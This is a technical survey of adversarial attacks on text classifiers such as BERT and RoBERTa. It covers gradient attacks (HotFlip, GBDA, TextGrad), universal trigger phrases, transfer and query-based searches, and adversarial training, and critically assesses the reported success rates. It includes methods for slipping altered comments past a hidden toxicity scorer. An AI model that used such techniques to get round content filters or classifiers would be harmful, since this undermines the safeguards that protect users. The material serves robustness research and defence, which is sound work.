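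They suggest that character-based models are more fragile because these models compute a separate representation for every misspelling, whereas a word-level model maps all unknown strings to a single "unknown" token. That may be true, but the 2% depends on the filters as much as on the classifier. With looser filters and more changes per text, HotFlip has since flipped over half of a BERT classifier's correct answers on similar reviews.

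### Where the estimate fails

HotFlip's estimate extends a straight line from the current text, but a swap is a jump to a different point, which may be far away. Suppose a classifier's margin depends on one internal number u:

margin = 1 − 2 max(0, u)

The function max(0, u), called a rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks and is flat wherever u is negative. At u = −0.5 the margin is 1 and its gradient is zero, so HotFlip scores every swap at 0. But a swap that raises u to 1.0 lowers the margin to −1 and flips the label. Zero scores are therefore not evidence of robustness, and some defences block gradient attacks only by creating such flat regions. HotFlip can also overestimate a swap's effect if the loss rises steeply at first and then levels off between the old word and the new one.

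One remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist flips and then run the model on each shortlisted text. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tried this in *White-to-Black* on a toxic-comment classifier they had trained. Random flipping needed an average of 56 character flips per comment, while ordinary HotFlip needed 13.8 with a beam of 1 and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Checking the shortlist reduced the average to 3.2, but each attack took 2.8 times as long as HotFlip with a beam of 10.

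The estimate can be much worse on larger models. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared HotFlip with a greedy search that queries the model for the actual effect of each change. Both used the same kind of candidate words and could change up to a quarter of the words in a film-review sentence. Against BERT, HotFlip succeeded 56% of the time and the greedy search 88%. Against RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, the figures were 23% and 91%. The searches may have differed in other ways, but since both had similar candidates available, most of HotFlip's failures on RoBERTa were on sentences for which an adversarial example existed.

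### Optimising a distribution over words

Image attacks avoid large jumps by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each. *Continuous relaxation* allows small steps in text by replacing the choice of a single word with a set of probabilities, which can change gradually. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in GBDA, an attack on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and the language model GPT-2.

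For a text of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, GBDA keeps a table Θ with *n* rows and V columns. The softmax turns each row Θ_i into probabilities π_i for the token at position *i*. Instead of one token's embedding, the model receives an average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j)

If the word with the embedding (1.0, 2.0) has probability 0.7 and the word with (0.8, 1.0) has probability 0.3, the model receives their weighted average, (0.94, 1.70). A small change in Θ moves this point slightly, so gradient descent works as it does for images.

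However, (0.94, 1.70) is not the embedding of any word, and an attack that optimised only such averages could settle on a mixture that fools the model although neither word does. GBDA reduces this risk by optimising random draws that lie close to single words. It adds random noise g_ij to each entry of Θ, divides by a *temperature* T, and applies the softmax:

draw_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

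This is the *Gumbel-softmax*. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the highest noisy entry an exact random draw from π_i. The temperature controls how much of the weight goes to that token. Suppose there are only two tokens, with entries of 2.0 and 1.0 and noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The noisy entries are 2.1 and 1.9, so the first token gets 55% of the weight at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings the draws closer to real text but makes the gradients less smooth.

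Guo and colleagues then adjust Θ to minimise the average of this sum over many draws:

max(margin + κ, 0) + λ_lm × improbability + λ_sim × dissimilarity

The first term reaches zero only when a wrong class beats the correct one by at least κ, a safety margin of 3, 5 or 10. Improbability is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which penalises text that does not read fluently. Dissimilarity is 1 minus BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text, judged in context, and gives rare words more weight. The two λ values weight these penalties.

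The search starts near the original text. Every entry of Θ starts at 0 except those of the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives each original token an initial probability of about 84% or 99%. After 100 rounds of adjustment with ten draws each, the attack samples real texts from the final distribution until the model misclassifies one.

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on 1,000 texts per task, with up to 100 samples per text. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, roughly as long as BERT-ATTACK, which uses only queries.

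These figures are upper bounds on BERT's robust accuracy only if the altered texts keep their labels. GBDA has no hard limit on the number or kind of changes, and a large enough gain in the first term can outweigh a penalty. In one example, a Sci/Tech item about the number of "personal computers" worldwide became an item about "personal consumers", and "PC Market" became "PC Index". The model's new answer, Business, is arguably correct. Another altered text has the European Union holding accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. Guo and colleagues used a sentence encoder to measure similarity and found an average cosine of 0.82 for the AG News texts.

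### Returning to real tokens

Every relaxed attack must turn its numbers back into text, and the result may no longer fool the model. The simplest approach is to take a small step in embedding space and choose the nearest real embedding. In the two-dimensional example above, a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the word from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.05, 1.90). The original word's embedding is still the nearest, so the word doesn't change. A step of 0.5 times the gradient leads to (1.25, 1.50), where the nearest embedding is (1.5, 1.5), although the estimate favoured (0.8, 1.0). Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and found that HotFlip's estimate converged faster.

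Sampling from a distribution avoids the nearest-word problem, but some samples fail to fool the model. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adds a second loss term, computed only on the distribution's most probable tokens, because a relaxed distribution can fool the model even when those tokens do not.

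Tokenisation causes another loss. Transformers usually split words into pieces, and an attack may spell a word with pieces that the tokeniser would never use for it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attack chose "jui" and "cy" to spell "juicy", which the tokeniser splits into "juic" and "y". The model then receives different tokens from those the attack optimised. This affected about 2% of tokens and made little difference to the results, which Guo and colleagues computed after retokenising the altered texts.

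Word pieces also prevent HotFlip's character edits from working on these models, because they have no gradient for individual letters. One wrong letter can change how the whole word is split. For example, BERT's tokeniser keeps "boston" whole but breaks "bosfon" into three pieces. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues split a word into a beginning, a middle and an end, then use the Gumbel-softmax to search for a new middle piece. They penalise changes in length or appearance so that the replacement looks like a misspelling.

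TextGrad, the attack of Hou and colleagues, returns to real tokens at every step instead of only at the end. It uses two sets of variables: z_i is 1 if the attack changes position *i* and 0 otherwise, and u_ij is 1 if it uses candidate *j* there. A masked language model supplies the candidates, and WordNet helps to remove antonyms. The attack may change at most *k* positions. The relaxation allows all these variables to take values between 0 and 1, which the attack treats as probabilities. Each step has three parts:

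1. Draw 20 real texts by deciding at random, with the current probabilities, which positions to change and which candidates to use.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of these texts, average the gradients, and move the probabilities in the direction that lowers the attack's loss.
3. Project the probabilities back to the nearest values that satisfy the limits.

Suppose *k* is 1 and a step leaves three positions with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which total 2.2. The projection subtracts 0.4 from each to bring the total down to 1, leaving 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The attack therefore chooses positions and words together, and a position can lose its share if none of its candidate words helps.

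The attack's loss is the margin, cut off at zero, plus a fluency penalty. Once a text fools the model, only the fluency penalty remains. At the end, TextGrad samples 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity. If all 20 fail, it restarts from another point, up to ten times.

The table gives attack success rates on undefended models. ALBERT is another relative of BERT. GBDA has results only for BERT because its published code did not support the other models.

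| Attack | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | SST-2, ALBERT | AG News, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.07% | 23.30% | 18.35% | 49.27% |
| GBDA | 85.70% | – | – | 70.28% |
| Greedy search with queries | 87.79% | 91.12% | 88.47% | 60.35% |
| TextGrad | 93.51% | 96.45% | 93.51% | 74.51% |

Sampling real texts before computing the gradient accounts for much of TextGrad's success. Without restarts, removing the sampling lowered its success rate against BERT from 90.27% to 78.30% on SST-2 and from 68.87% to 54.23% on AG News.

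The human check was less favourable. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had succeeded, and asked four annotators to label the altered versions as positive or negative. The annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If that sample were typical, TextGrad's valid success rate against BERT would be about 41% instead of 93.51%. The sample is small, and it included no unaltered sentences to measure how often annotators disagree with the original labels without an attack, but annotator error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

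### One phrase for every input

The attacks so far tailor a separate change to each text. A *universal trigger* is a fixed sequence of tokens that an attacker can add to any input to produce a chosen wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues find one by minimising the average loss for the wrong class over a batch of texts. They start with a neutral sequence such as "the the the", compute the gradient at each trigger position averaged over the batch, and use HotFlip's estimate to rank replacements from the whole vocabulary. They then test the best candidates on the batch with a beam search and repeat the process with new batches.

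On film reviews, they excluded words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a hostile review would make the test meaningless. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a pre-BERT classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed before the text. It also found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with ten words.

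The sentence pairs in SNLI have three possible labels: the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data, whose writers had used certain words mainly for certain labels. Of all the words in the second sentences, "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Adding other words with strong associations, chosen without gradients, also cut the model's accuracy on entailment pairs, to 2.26% for "no" and 1.45% for "tv". Some pairs may not keep their label when "nobody" or "no" is added, because these words can negate a sentence, so "tv" is better evidence of a real error.

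*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes other kinds of universal attack. Gao and Oates add the same small vector to the embedding of every token. This works on texts of any length and exposes a weakness inside the model, but it doesn't produce a text that someone could submit. Song and colleagues generate triggers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct text, so that the triggers read like ordinary English.

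Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, also look for natural-sounding triggers. They keep Wallace and colleagues' search but accept only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalise triggers that GPT-2 finds improbable. They report results on positive reviews from the development part of SST, the collection from which SST-2 comes:

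| Source of the trigger | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | 91% |
| Small step, then nearest word | not its forefront | 68% |
| Chosen by hand | bad bad bad | 38% |
| Random words, selected by loss | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11% |
| Search of Wallace and colleagues | sucks lifeless lifeless | 9% |
| Search with both filters | irredeemably disgusting garbage | 4% |

The first two searches with gradients illustrate how much is lost by returning to the nearest word (68% against 9%). But Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words, and a favourable review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is no longer clearly favourable, so the classifier may be right to call some of these texts negative. Random words came within three percentage points of the unfiltered gradient search, so gradients add little when the trigger is allowed to state the opposite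 opinion. The triggers are more grammatical than those of 2019, but the comparison does not show that natural phrases without sentiment words would work as well.

### Attacking a model whose gradients are hidden

An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters can still use gradients from another model. The attacker trains or downloads a *surrogate* model for the same task, makes adversarial examples for it, and submits them to the target. An example *transfers* if the target also misclassifies it.

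Hou and colleagues measured how often adversarial texts transfer between BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2. TextGrad fooled the model it was optimising against in 94% to 96% of cases, but the same texts fooled either of the other two in only 50% to 65%. Texts from TextFooler, which uses a query-based search, transferred in 21% to 38% of cases. A model that withstands transferred texts may therefore still be easy to attack directly.

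Making many attempts per text can make up for much of this loss. Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's distribution on GPT-2, then submitted samples from it to BERT, up to 1,000 per text, stopping at the first wrong label. This required only BERT's predicted labels, not its scores. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. BERT-ATTACK, which uses the model's scores, reduced it to 10.6% with 213 queries. Samples from GPT-2 distributions also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB from 95.2% to 17.4%.

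However, the transferred texts were less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.69 on AG News, compared with 0.82 when GBDA attacked BERT directly. Guo and colleagues found that weakening the similarity penalty made transfer easier, but the same result would appear if more of the texts had changed so much that their correct label was different.

An attack found with several surrogates is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of one of them. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of two SNLI models, then tested the triggers on a third. The third model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90 percentage points, slightly more than the surrogates' did. All three models had learned from the same data, so a trigger that exploits the associations between words and labels in that data has a good chance of working on any of them.

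Gil and colleagues recorded the character flips that HotFlip made against their own toxicity classifier and trained a second network to predict the next flip from the text alone. This network attacks without gradients and was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with beams of 5 and 10. It changed the answer of a toxicity scorer with hidden parameters on 42% of 136 comments. In a separate test on similarly altered comments, annotators marked 87.6% as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments.

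## Finding a flip with queries alone

An attacker without gradients can submit a text, read the output and use it to choose the next text. Each submission is a *query*. The attacker may have to pay for queries or stay under a limit, and a tester has limited computer time, so the number of queries a black-box attack needs matters as well as its success rate.

*TextAttack* describes an attack by its goal, allowed replacements, constraints and search method. The first three determine which texts would count as successful attacks, and the search method determines which texts to submit to the classifier and in what order. Two attacks with the same perturbation set, called the search space in comparisons of attacks, can therefore differ in how much of it they explore. If the classifier returns scores, most methods track the probability of the correct class and try to lower it until another class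 scores higher.

### Greedy search and TextFooler

Plain greedy search tries every allowed swap at every position, keeps the one that lowers the probability most, and starts again from the new text. With 100 words and 50 candidates per word, the first round takes 5,000 queries, and changing every word once would take 252,500.

TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), avoids most of this cost by deciding first which words are worth changing:

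1. Delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text, and note how far the probability of the correct class falls.
2. Sort the words by the size of the fall, leaving out stopwords such as "about" and "after".
3. Take the near neighbours of the first word on the list (up to 50 in the version that TextAttack distributes), discard those that break a constraint, and submit the text with each of the others.
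4. Stop if the label flips. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

For the same 100-word text, this takes at most 100 + 5,000 = 5,100 queries, and usually far fewer because the label flips after a few words are replaced. However, the effect of deleting a word is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing it. Deleting a word may change the classifier's output greatly even if the word has no acceptable synonym. PWWS, another method from 2019, therefore ranks words by the effect of hiding each one multiplied by the effect of its best replacement, but it has to try all the replacements before ranking the words.

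*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ranked greedy search but changes the source of the candidates. To attack a BERT classifier, it measures each word's importance by masking it, then takes replacements from the words that another copy of BERT predicts for that position.

### Where greedy search gets stuck

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, and the attacker has three possible swaps, A, B and C, at different positions. The label flips when the probability drops below 0.50.

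| Swaps made | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.78 |
| C | 0.77 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.52 |

Greedy search takes A first, because A has the largest effect by itself, and then adds C. It can then only add B, which leaves the probability at 0.52, so the search ends without a flip. Because it never undoes a swap, it misses the adversarial example that uses only B and C.

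A beam search of width 2 keeps the two best texts from the first round, the one with A and the one with C. Adding B to the text with C flips the label. Beam search and greedy search both submit six different altered texts here, but on longer texts a beam of width *b* needs about *b* times as many queries as greedy search. Beam search can also fail. If a fourth swap, D, lowered the probability to 0.75 by itself, a beam of width 2 would keep the texts with A and D and might never try B and C together.

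A search that tries the words in a fixed order, as TextFooler does, would find B and C only if A came last. A random order puts A last one time in three, so a search with a poor ranking sometimes finds a flip that a full greedy search misses.

### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Another way to avoid committing to A is to keep many altered texts at once and combine them. GeneticAttack, the method of *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, borrows this idea from natural selection. It begins with 60 copies of the text, each with one changed word, and repeats the following steps for up to 20 generations:

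1. *Evaluation.* Compare the probabilities that the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. Stop if the best text already receives that label.
2. *Selection.* Carry the best text over unchanged, then draw pairs of parents for the other places, favouring texts with a higher probability of the wrong label.
3. *Crossover.* Build a child from each pair by taking the word at every position from one parent or the other, with equal chances.
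4. *Mutation.* Pick a random word in the child, preferring words with many near neighbours. Find up to eight neighbours, keep the four that a language model finds most likely in context, and insert the one that raises the probability of the wrong label most.

In the example above, a parent with swap B and a parent with swap C have one chance in four of producing a child with both. Crossover can therefore combine two swaps that look weak separately, although the mutation that follows may add A and undo the flip. Each mutation uses up to four queries, so a full run of 20 generations takes roughly 60 × 4 × 20 = 4,800 queries.

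GeneticAttack flipped 97% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, shortened to 100 words, by changing an average of 14.7% of the words. The classifier was an LSTM, a type of network common before BERT, with 90% accuracy. On SNLI, where the sentences the attack could change averaged nine words, it flipped 70% of 500 examples. A baseline that only applied the same mutation step repeatedly to a single text had a success rate of 52% on IMDB. That baseline picks its words at random, so the difference is not evidence that evolving a population of texts works better than a ranked search or a beam search.

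*Particle swarm optimisation* also keeps a population, but its members move towards good solutions instead of breeding. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) combined it with candidates from HowNet. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) explains that in the text version, a particle's position is an altered text and its velocity is a list of probabilities, one for each word, that the word will change. Each text takes on words from its own best version so far and from the best version found by any member of the swarm.

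### The same search space and the same budget

A new attack often combines a new search method with a new search space, so either could explain a higher success rate, as with TextFooler's published lead over GeneticAttack. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) cites a more severe case, a paper that claimed its sampling method was better than GeneticAttack without setting any constraint to preserve meaning.

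To separate the two causes, Yoo and colleagues ran all the searches in the same three spaces, with candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. Every space required a matching part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9 by one measure or another. They attacked BERT classifiers on Yelp reviews, MR film reviews and SNLI, and LSTMs on the two sets of reviews. These are the results for BERT with WordNet candidates and no limit on queries, where the query counts are averages per successful attack:

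| Search method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | MR: success | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranked by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Ranked by PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
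| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The methods differ much more in how many queries they use than in how often they succeed. On Yelp, the beam search's success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the search ranked by deletion, but it used about 40 times as many queries. Review length accounts for much of the difference in queries, because the number needed grows with the square of the word count for greedy and beam search, but only in proportion to it for a ranked search. The genetic algorithm beat the beam search of width 8 in only one of 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, and it needed more queries in 11 of the 15. The particle swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 percentage points above the beam search's, but it used about six times as many queries.

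The benefit of ranking the words by deletion also depends on the search space. The ranking seems almost useless in this table, but with HowNet candidates on Yelp, the attack succeeded on 91.9% of the reviews when it used the ranking, compared with 72.3% when it used a random order.

The search space had a larger effect on the success rate than the search algorithm. Against BERT on Yelp, greedy search succeeded 39.5% of the time with embedding neighbours, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. Particle swarm search beat greedy search in both the spaces where they were compared, by 96.6% to 93.2% with HowNet and by 74.9% to 63.2% with WordNet. But if one paper had reported only greedy search with HowNet and another only the swarm with WordNet, greedy search would have looked better, at 93.2% to 74.9%.

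Success rates measured without a query limit can also mislead. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries per text, the ranked searches did best on both sets of reviews at small limits, greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones, and the two population methods lagged behind. Ranking by deletion uses one query per word before the first swap, so at the very smallest limits even a random order did better. Reports of accuracy under attack should therefore state the query limit, since a classifier that withstands 200 queries per text may fail against 20,000.

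Beam search also altered the texts least. On Yelp reviews that every method had flipped with embedding neighbours as replacement words, the beam of width 8 changed 3.2% of the words and the search ranked by deletion changed 6.9%. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two. For longer texts they recommend a ranked search, or beam or swarm search if the number of queries doesn't matter. This suggests that a tester could run a ranked search on the whole test set, then use beam or swarm search only on the texts it fails to flip.

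### When the classifier returns only a label

All these methods need scores. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) studies the hard-label setting, where the classifier returns only a label. In the example with three swaps, six of the seven altered texts would get the same label as the original. The attacker could not see that A brings the text closer to a flip than B does, so would have no reason to prefer one swap to another.

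Hard-label attacks get around this by starting on the other side, with a text that the classifier already gets wrong:

1. Replace many words with random candidates until the label is wrong.
2. Put original words back, keeping each restoration only if the label stays wrong.
3. For each word that is still different, look for a replacement closer in meaning to the original, again accepting it only if the label stays wrong.

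The attacker can now guide the search without scores by computing how similar each text is to the original, and needs the classifier only to check whether the text is still misclassified. In each round, *HQA-Attack* (2024) restores original words and then improves the remaining replacements one at a time. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead keeps a population of misclassified texts and selects for similarity to the original. LeapAttack estimates a gradient from random samples.

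The number of queries depends mainly on how many words differ between the starting text and the original. Suppose 12 differ, and in each round the attack tests restoring each changed word separately and keeps the restoration that brings the text closest to the original. Getting down to three changed words takes 12 + 11 + … + 4 = 72 queries, and three more confirm that none of the remaining words can be restored. Testing 50 replacements for each of them adds 150, for a total of 225, plus the queries used to find the starting text. The label-only attack by Guo and colleagues averaged 107 queries on AG News, but it sampled from a distribution already optimised with GPT-2's gradients.

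Like greedy search, walking back can get stuck when restoring any single word would undo the attack, even though a smaller set of changes would also fool the classifier. The success rate of a hard-label attack can also be misleading, because a first step that may change any number of words will find a wrong label for most texts, possibly after destroying their meaning. If the perturbation set limits the share of changed words, the tester should count only the attacks that finish within the limit.

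### Recent attacks

Work from 2024 to 2026 has mostly recombined these parts. Fazla and colleagues put a wide beam behind candidates from a masked language model in BeamAttack. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, return to the genetic algorithm with GAversary. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, restrict their SP-Attack to one word per text. The table gives results against BERT classifiers:

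| Attack | Texts | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | News articles, credible or not | 100% | 4.8%* | 4,328 |
| BeamAttack | Rumours on Twitter | 80% | – | 10,619 |
| GAversary | MR film reviews | 77% | 20.7% | 133 |
| GAversary | AG News | 23% | 12.3% | 218 |
| SP-Attack | MR film reviews | 93.5% | One word | At most about 1,600 |
| SP-Attack | AG News | 82.7% | One word | At most about 2,150 |

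*Average over three classifiers, including BERT.

BeamAttack works through a ranked list of words, collects several successful texts and returns the one with the highest automatic similarity score. Against BERT, it succeeded on 80% to 100% of the texts in five misinformation tasks, using an average of 1,373 to 10,619 queries. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 44% to 96%, using 80 to 774 queries. Fazla and colleagues give a success rate of over 99% in their summary, which does not hold for every task and model. The successful texts they analysed correspond to a rate of 97.16%.

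Tests by Fazla and colleagues suggest that much of the extra searching is unnecessary for finding errors. On 30 passages from a propaganda-detection task, with an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier, a beam of width 10 flipped 93% with 531 queries per text, and a beam of width 20 flipped all of them with 1,334. A width of 100 used 16,500 queries and raised only the similarity score, from 0.56 to 0.63. They also tried ranking the words with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. On the rumour task, LIME used nearly three times as many queries as ranking by masking and lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%. Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's texts kept their meaning, so a tester might do better to use some of the queries to find candidates that pass stricter filters.

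GAversary stores each altered text as a list of replacements and mutates it with words whose embeddings fit the surrounding context. It cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, which gives the 77% success rate in the table. BAE, which uses a masked language model, reduced accuracy to 36.5% by changing 13.7% of the words, with 63 queries. A2T, which ranks words by gradient and is meant to be fast enough for training, left accuracy at 59.8% with 18 queries.

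Yoo and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison. Singh and colleagues place no constraint on part of speech or similarity in GAversary, so its advantage may come from the larger search space, and it did change about 50% more words than BAE on MR. Some of the changes are plainly bad, such as "per" in place of "the", and others swap one Australian city for another. The query counts are also hard to explain. Singh and colleagues give the population as 60 in one place and 20 in another, and build each member of the first generation with five mutations. Even 20 members would need 100 mutations, and each mutation uses the classifier's output to choose among several candidates. An average of 133 queries seems low for that, unless the software left many repeated queries out of the count.

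SP-Attack builds on the observation that older attacks often succeed by changing a single word. When Xu and colleagues ran CLARE and TextFooler against BERT on MR, 66% and 49% of the successful texts, respectively, differed from the original in only one word. The same word often worked in many texts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the predicted label from business to technology news.

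They therefore define a word's *flip capability* κ as the share of correctly classified texts whose label the word can change when it replaces some word in the text:

κ(w) = (number of texts that w can flip at some position) / (number of correctly classified texts)

Xu and colleagues measured κ exactly for a BERT classifier by trying every word of its vocabulary at every position, which took 197 hours of GPU time for AG News and 115 for MR. The average word could flip 9.1% of the AG News items and 16.2% of the MR film reviews. These figures include flips regardless of meaning or fluency, so a human check would reject many of them. SP-Attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at all positions and selects from the resulting flips by similarity and fluency. An average AG News item of 43 words has 43 × 50 = 2,150 such versions, which sets the maximum in the table.

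SP-Attack needs only queries once someone with access to the model's gradients has compiled its list of 50 words. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who leaks the list. People they surveyed said that 93% of SP-Attack's altered texts on MR and 87% on AG News kept their original label, compared with 69% and 80% of TextFooler's. If those samples are typical, SP-Attack's valid success rate is about 87% on MR and 72% on AG News. GAversary flipped only 23% of AG News items and made far more changes per text, probably because it can use only words with suitable embeddings, while SP-Attack can put a powerful word anywhere.

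A language model can also rewrite the whole text, which needs no search over words. The paraphrase attack of Ahmed and colleagues on Bangla sentiment classifiers uses a paraphrasing model to generate one new version of each sentence and submits it, which takes two queries per text including the original. Their back-translation attack works the same way. Both rewrite the sentence without using the classifier's output, so it is unsurprising that word substitution, which adapts to that output, was more effective. The strongest attack in their comparison was BAE, with a success rate of 54.2%. A fairer test of rewriting would submit as many paraphrases as BAE makes queries.

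Alajmi and colleagues report a much larger effect in Arabic, where paraphrasing reduced the performance of five sentiment models by an average of 76%. If this refers to accuracy, the models were right on less than a quarter of the rewritten texts, while guessing between the two classes would have been right on about half. Rewording that preserves the sentiment should not make a classifier choose the opposite label that consistently. Either the attack selected paraphrases that had already fooled the model, or many paraphrases reversed the sentiment and the classifier was right to change its answer.

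## Training on adversarial texts

A tester who has found adversarial examples can add them to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the classifier. This is *adversarial training*, and according to Goyal and colleagues, most work on defending text models uses some form of it. The forms differ in how they produce the altered texts and how much computation each one requires.

### The min-max objective

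Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training texts as written, while adversarial training aims to lower the loss on the worst version of each text. With θ for the model's parameters, S(x) for the perturbation set of text *x* and J for the loss, the objective is

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If S(x) contains only *x*, this is ordinary training. When the loss on a text is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above 50%. If the worst-case loss is below that threshold, the classifier labels every allowed version of the text correctly, so the text counts towards robust accuracy.

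No practical search finds the exact maximum of a neural network's loss over a large set of word changes, so training uses whatever altered text an attack finds. The loss on that text is never higher than the true maximum and may be far below it, so training lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss. The search also has to be repeated during training, because a text that fooled the model may no longer do so once its parameters have changed.

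In image recognition, the inner search takes a few small gradient steps per picture, and Ebrahimi and colleagues call this approach one of the most effective defences for images. With text, every training example needs its own search over discrete edits. The table compares the computation needed for some searches from earlier sections with that for one ordinary training step, which is a forward and a backward pass. It uses the common approximation that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one training step takes as much as three queries.

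| Inner search for one text | Work | Equivalent training steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, all flips chosen from one gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 |
| A2T, at its average for short film reviews | 18 queries | 6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10, 20 edits | 200 forward and 200 backward passes | 200 |
| TextFooler, 100 words, at most | 5,100 queries | 1,700 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on about 108,000 news items for up to 25 rounds, or up to 2.7 million steps of one item each. Running the beam search at each step would have added the equivalent of 540 million more steps.

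The objective also assumes that *y* is still the correct label for every text in S(x). If an edit reverses the meaning, the classifier learns the wrong label. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly generated trigger phrases, added them to film reviews and retrained their model, which raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. But the triggers themselves express sentiment, so the model may have learned to ignore real praise or criticism.

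### Cheaper ways to fill the inner step

*Random augmentation* makes altered copies of the training texts without using the model. It needs no search or gradients, the copies remain usable throughout training, and random typing errors may resemble those of ordinary users. However, random changes rarely come close to the worst case. The network that Jia and colleagues trained on randomly reworded reviews was only 35.2% accurate under attack.

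*Embedding noise* avoids discrete search by moving the embeddings themselves. Miyato and colleagues introduced this for text in 2017. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding, the noise of length ε with the largest estimated effect is

r = ε g / ‖g‖

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the word is at (1.0, 2.0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). With ε = 0.5, the worst noise moves the word to (1.22, 1.55) and raises the loss by an estimated 0.56. Finding this point takes one extra forward and backward pass. However, no word has that embedding. The most damaging real replacement, at (0.8, 1.0), raises the estimated loss by 0.90, but it lies 1.02 away, so training never covers it. Increasing ε to 1.02 would include it, but the worst noise of that length raises the estimated loss by 1.14, more than any candidate word can. The method can therefore miss real swaps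 when ε is small and train against impossible ones when ε is large.

A third approach keeps each word's perturbed embedding within the *convex hull* of its allowed replacements, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For example, the hull of (0.8, 1.0) and (1.5, 1.5) includes their midpoint, (1.15, 1.25). The attacker can adjust the weights for every word in the text at once by gradient steps. Unlike a ball of noise, the hull always includes all the allowed words, and their positions determine its shape. As with the mixtures in GBDA, the worst point need not be a real word, so training may defend against inputs that nobody can type. The method also needs a list of replacements for each word and several gradient steps per text, and it doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

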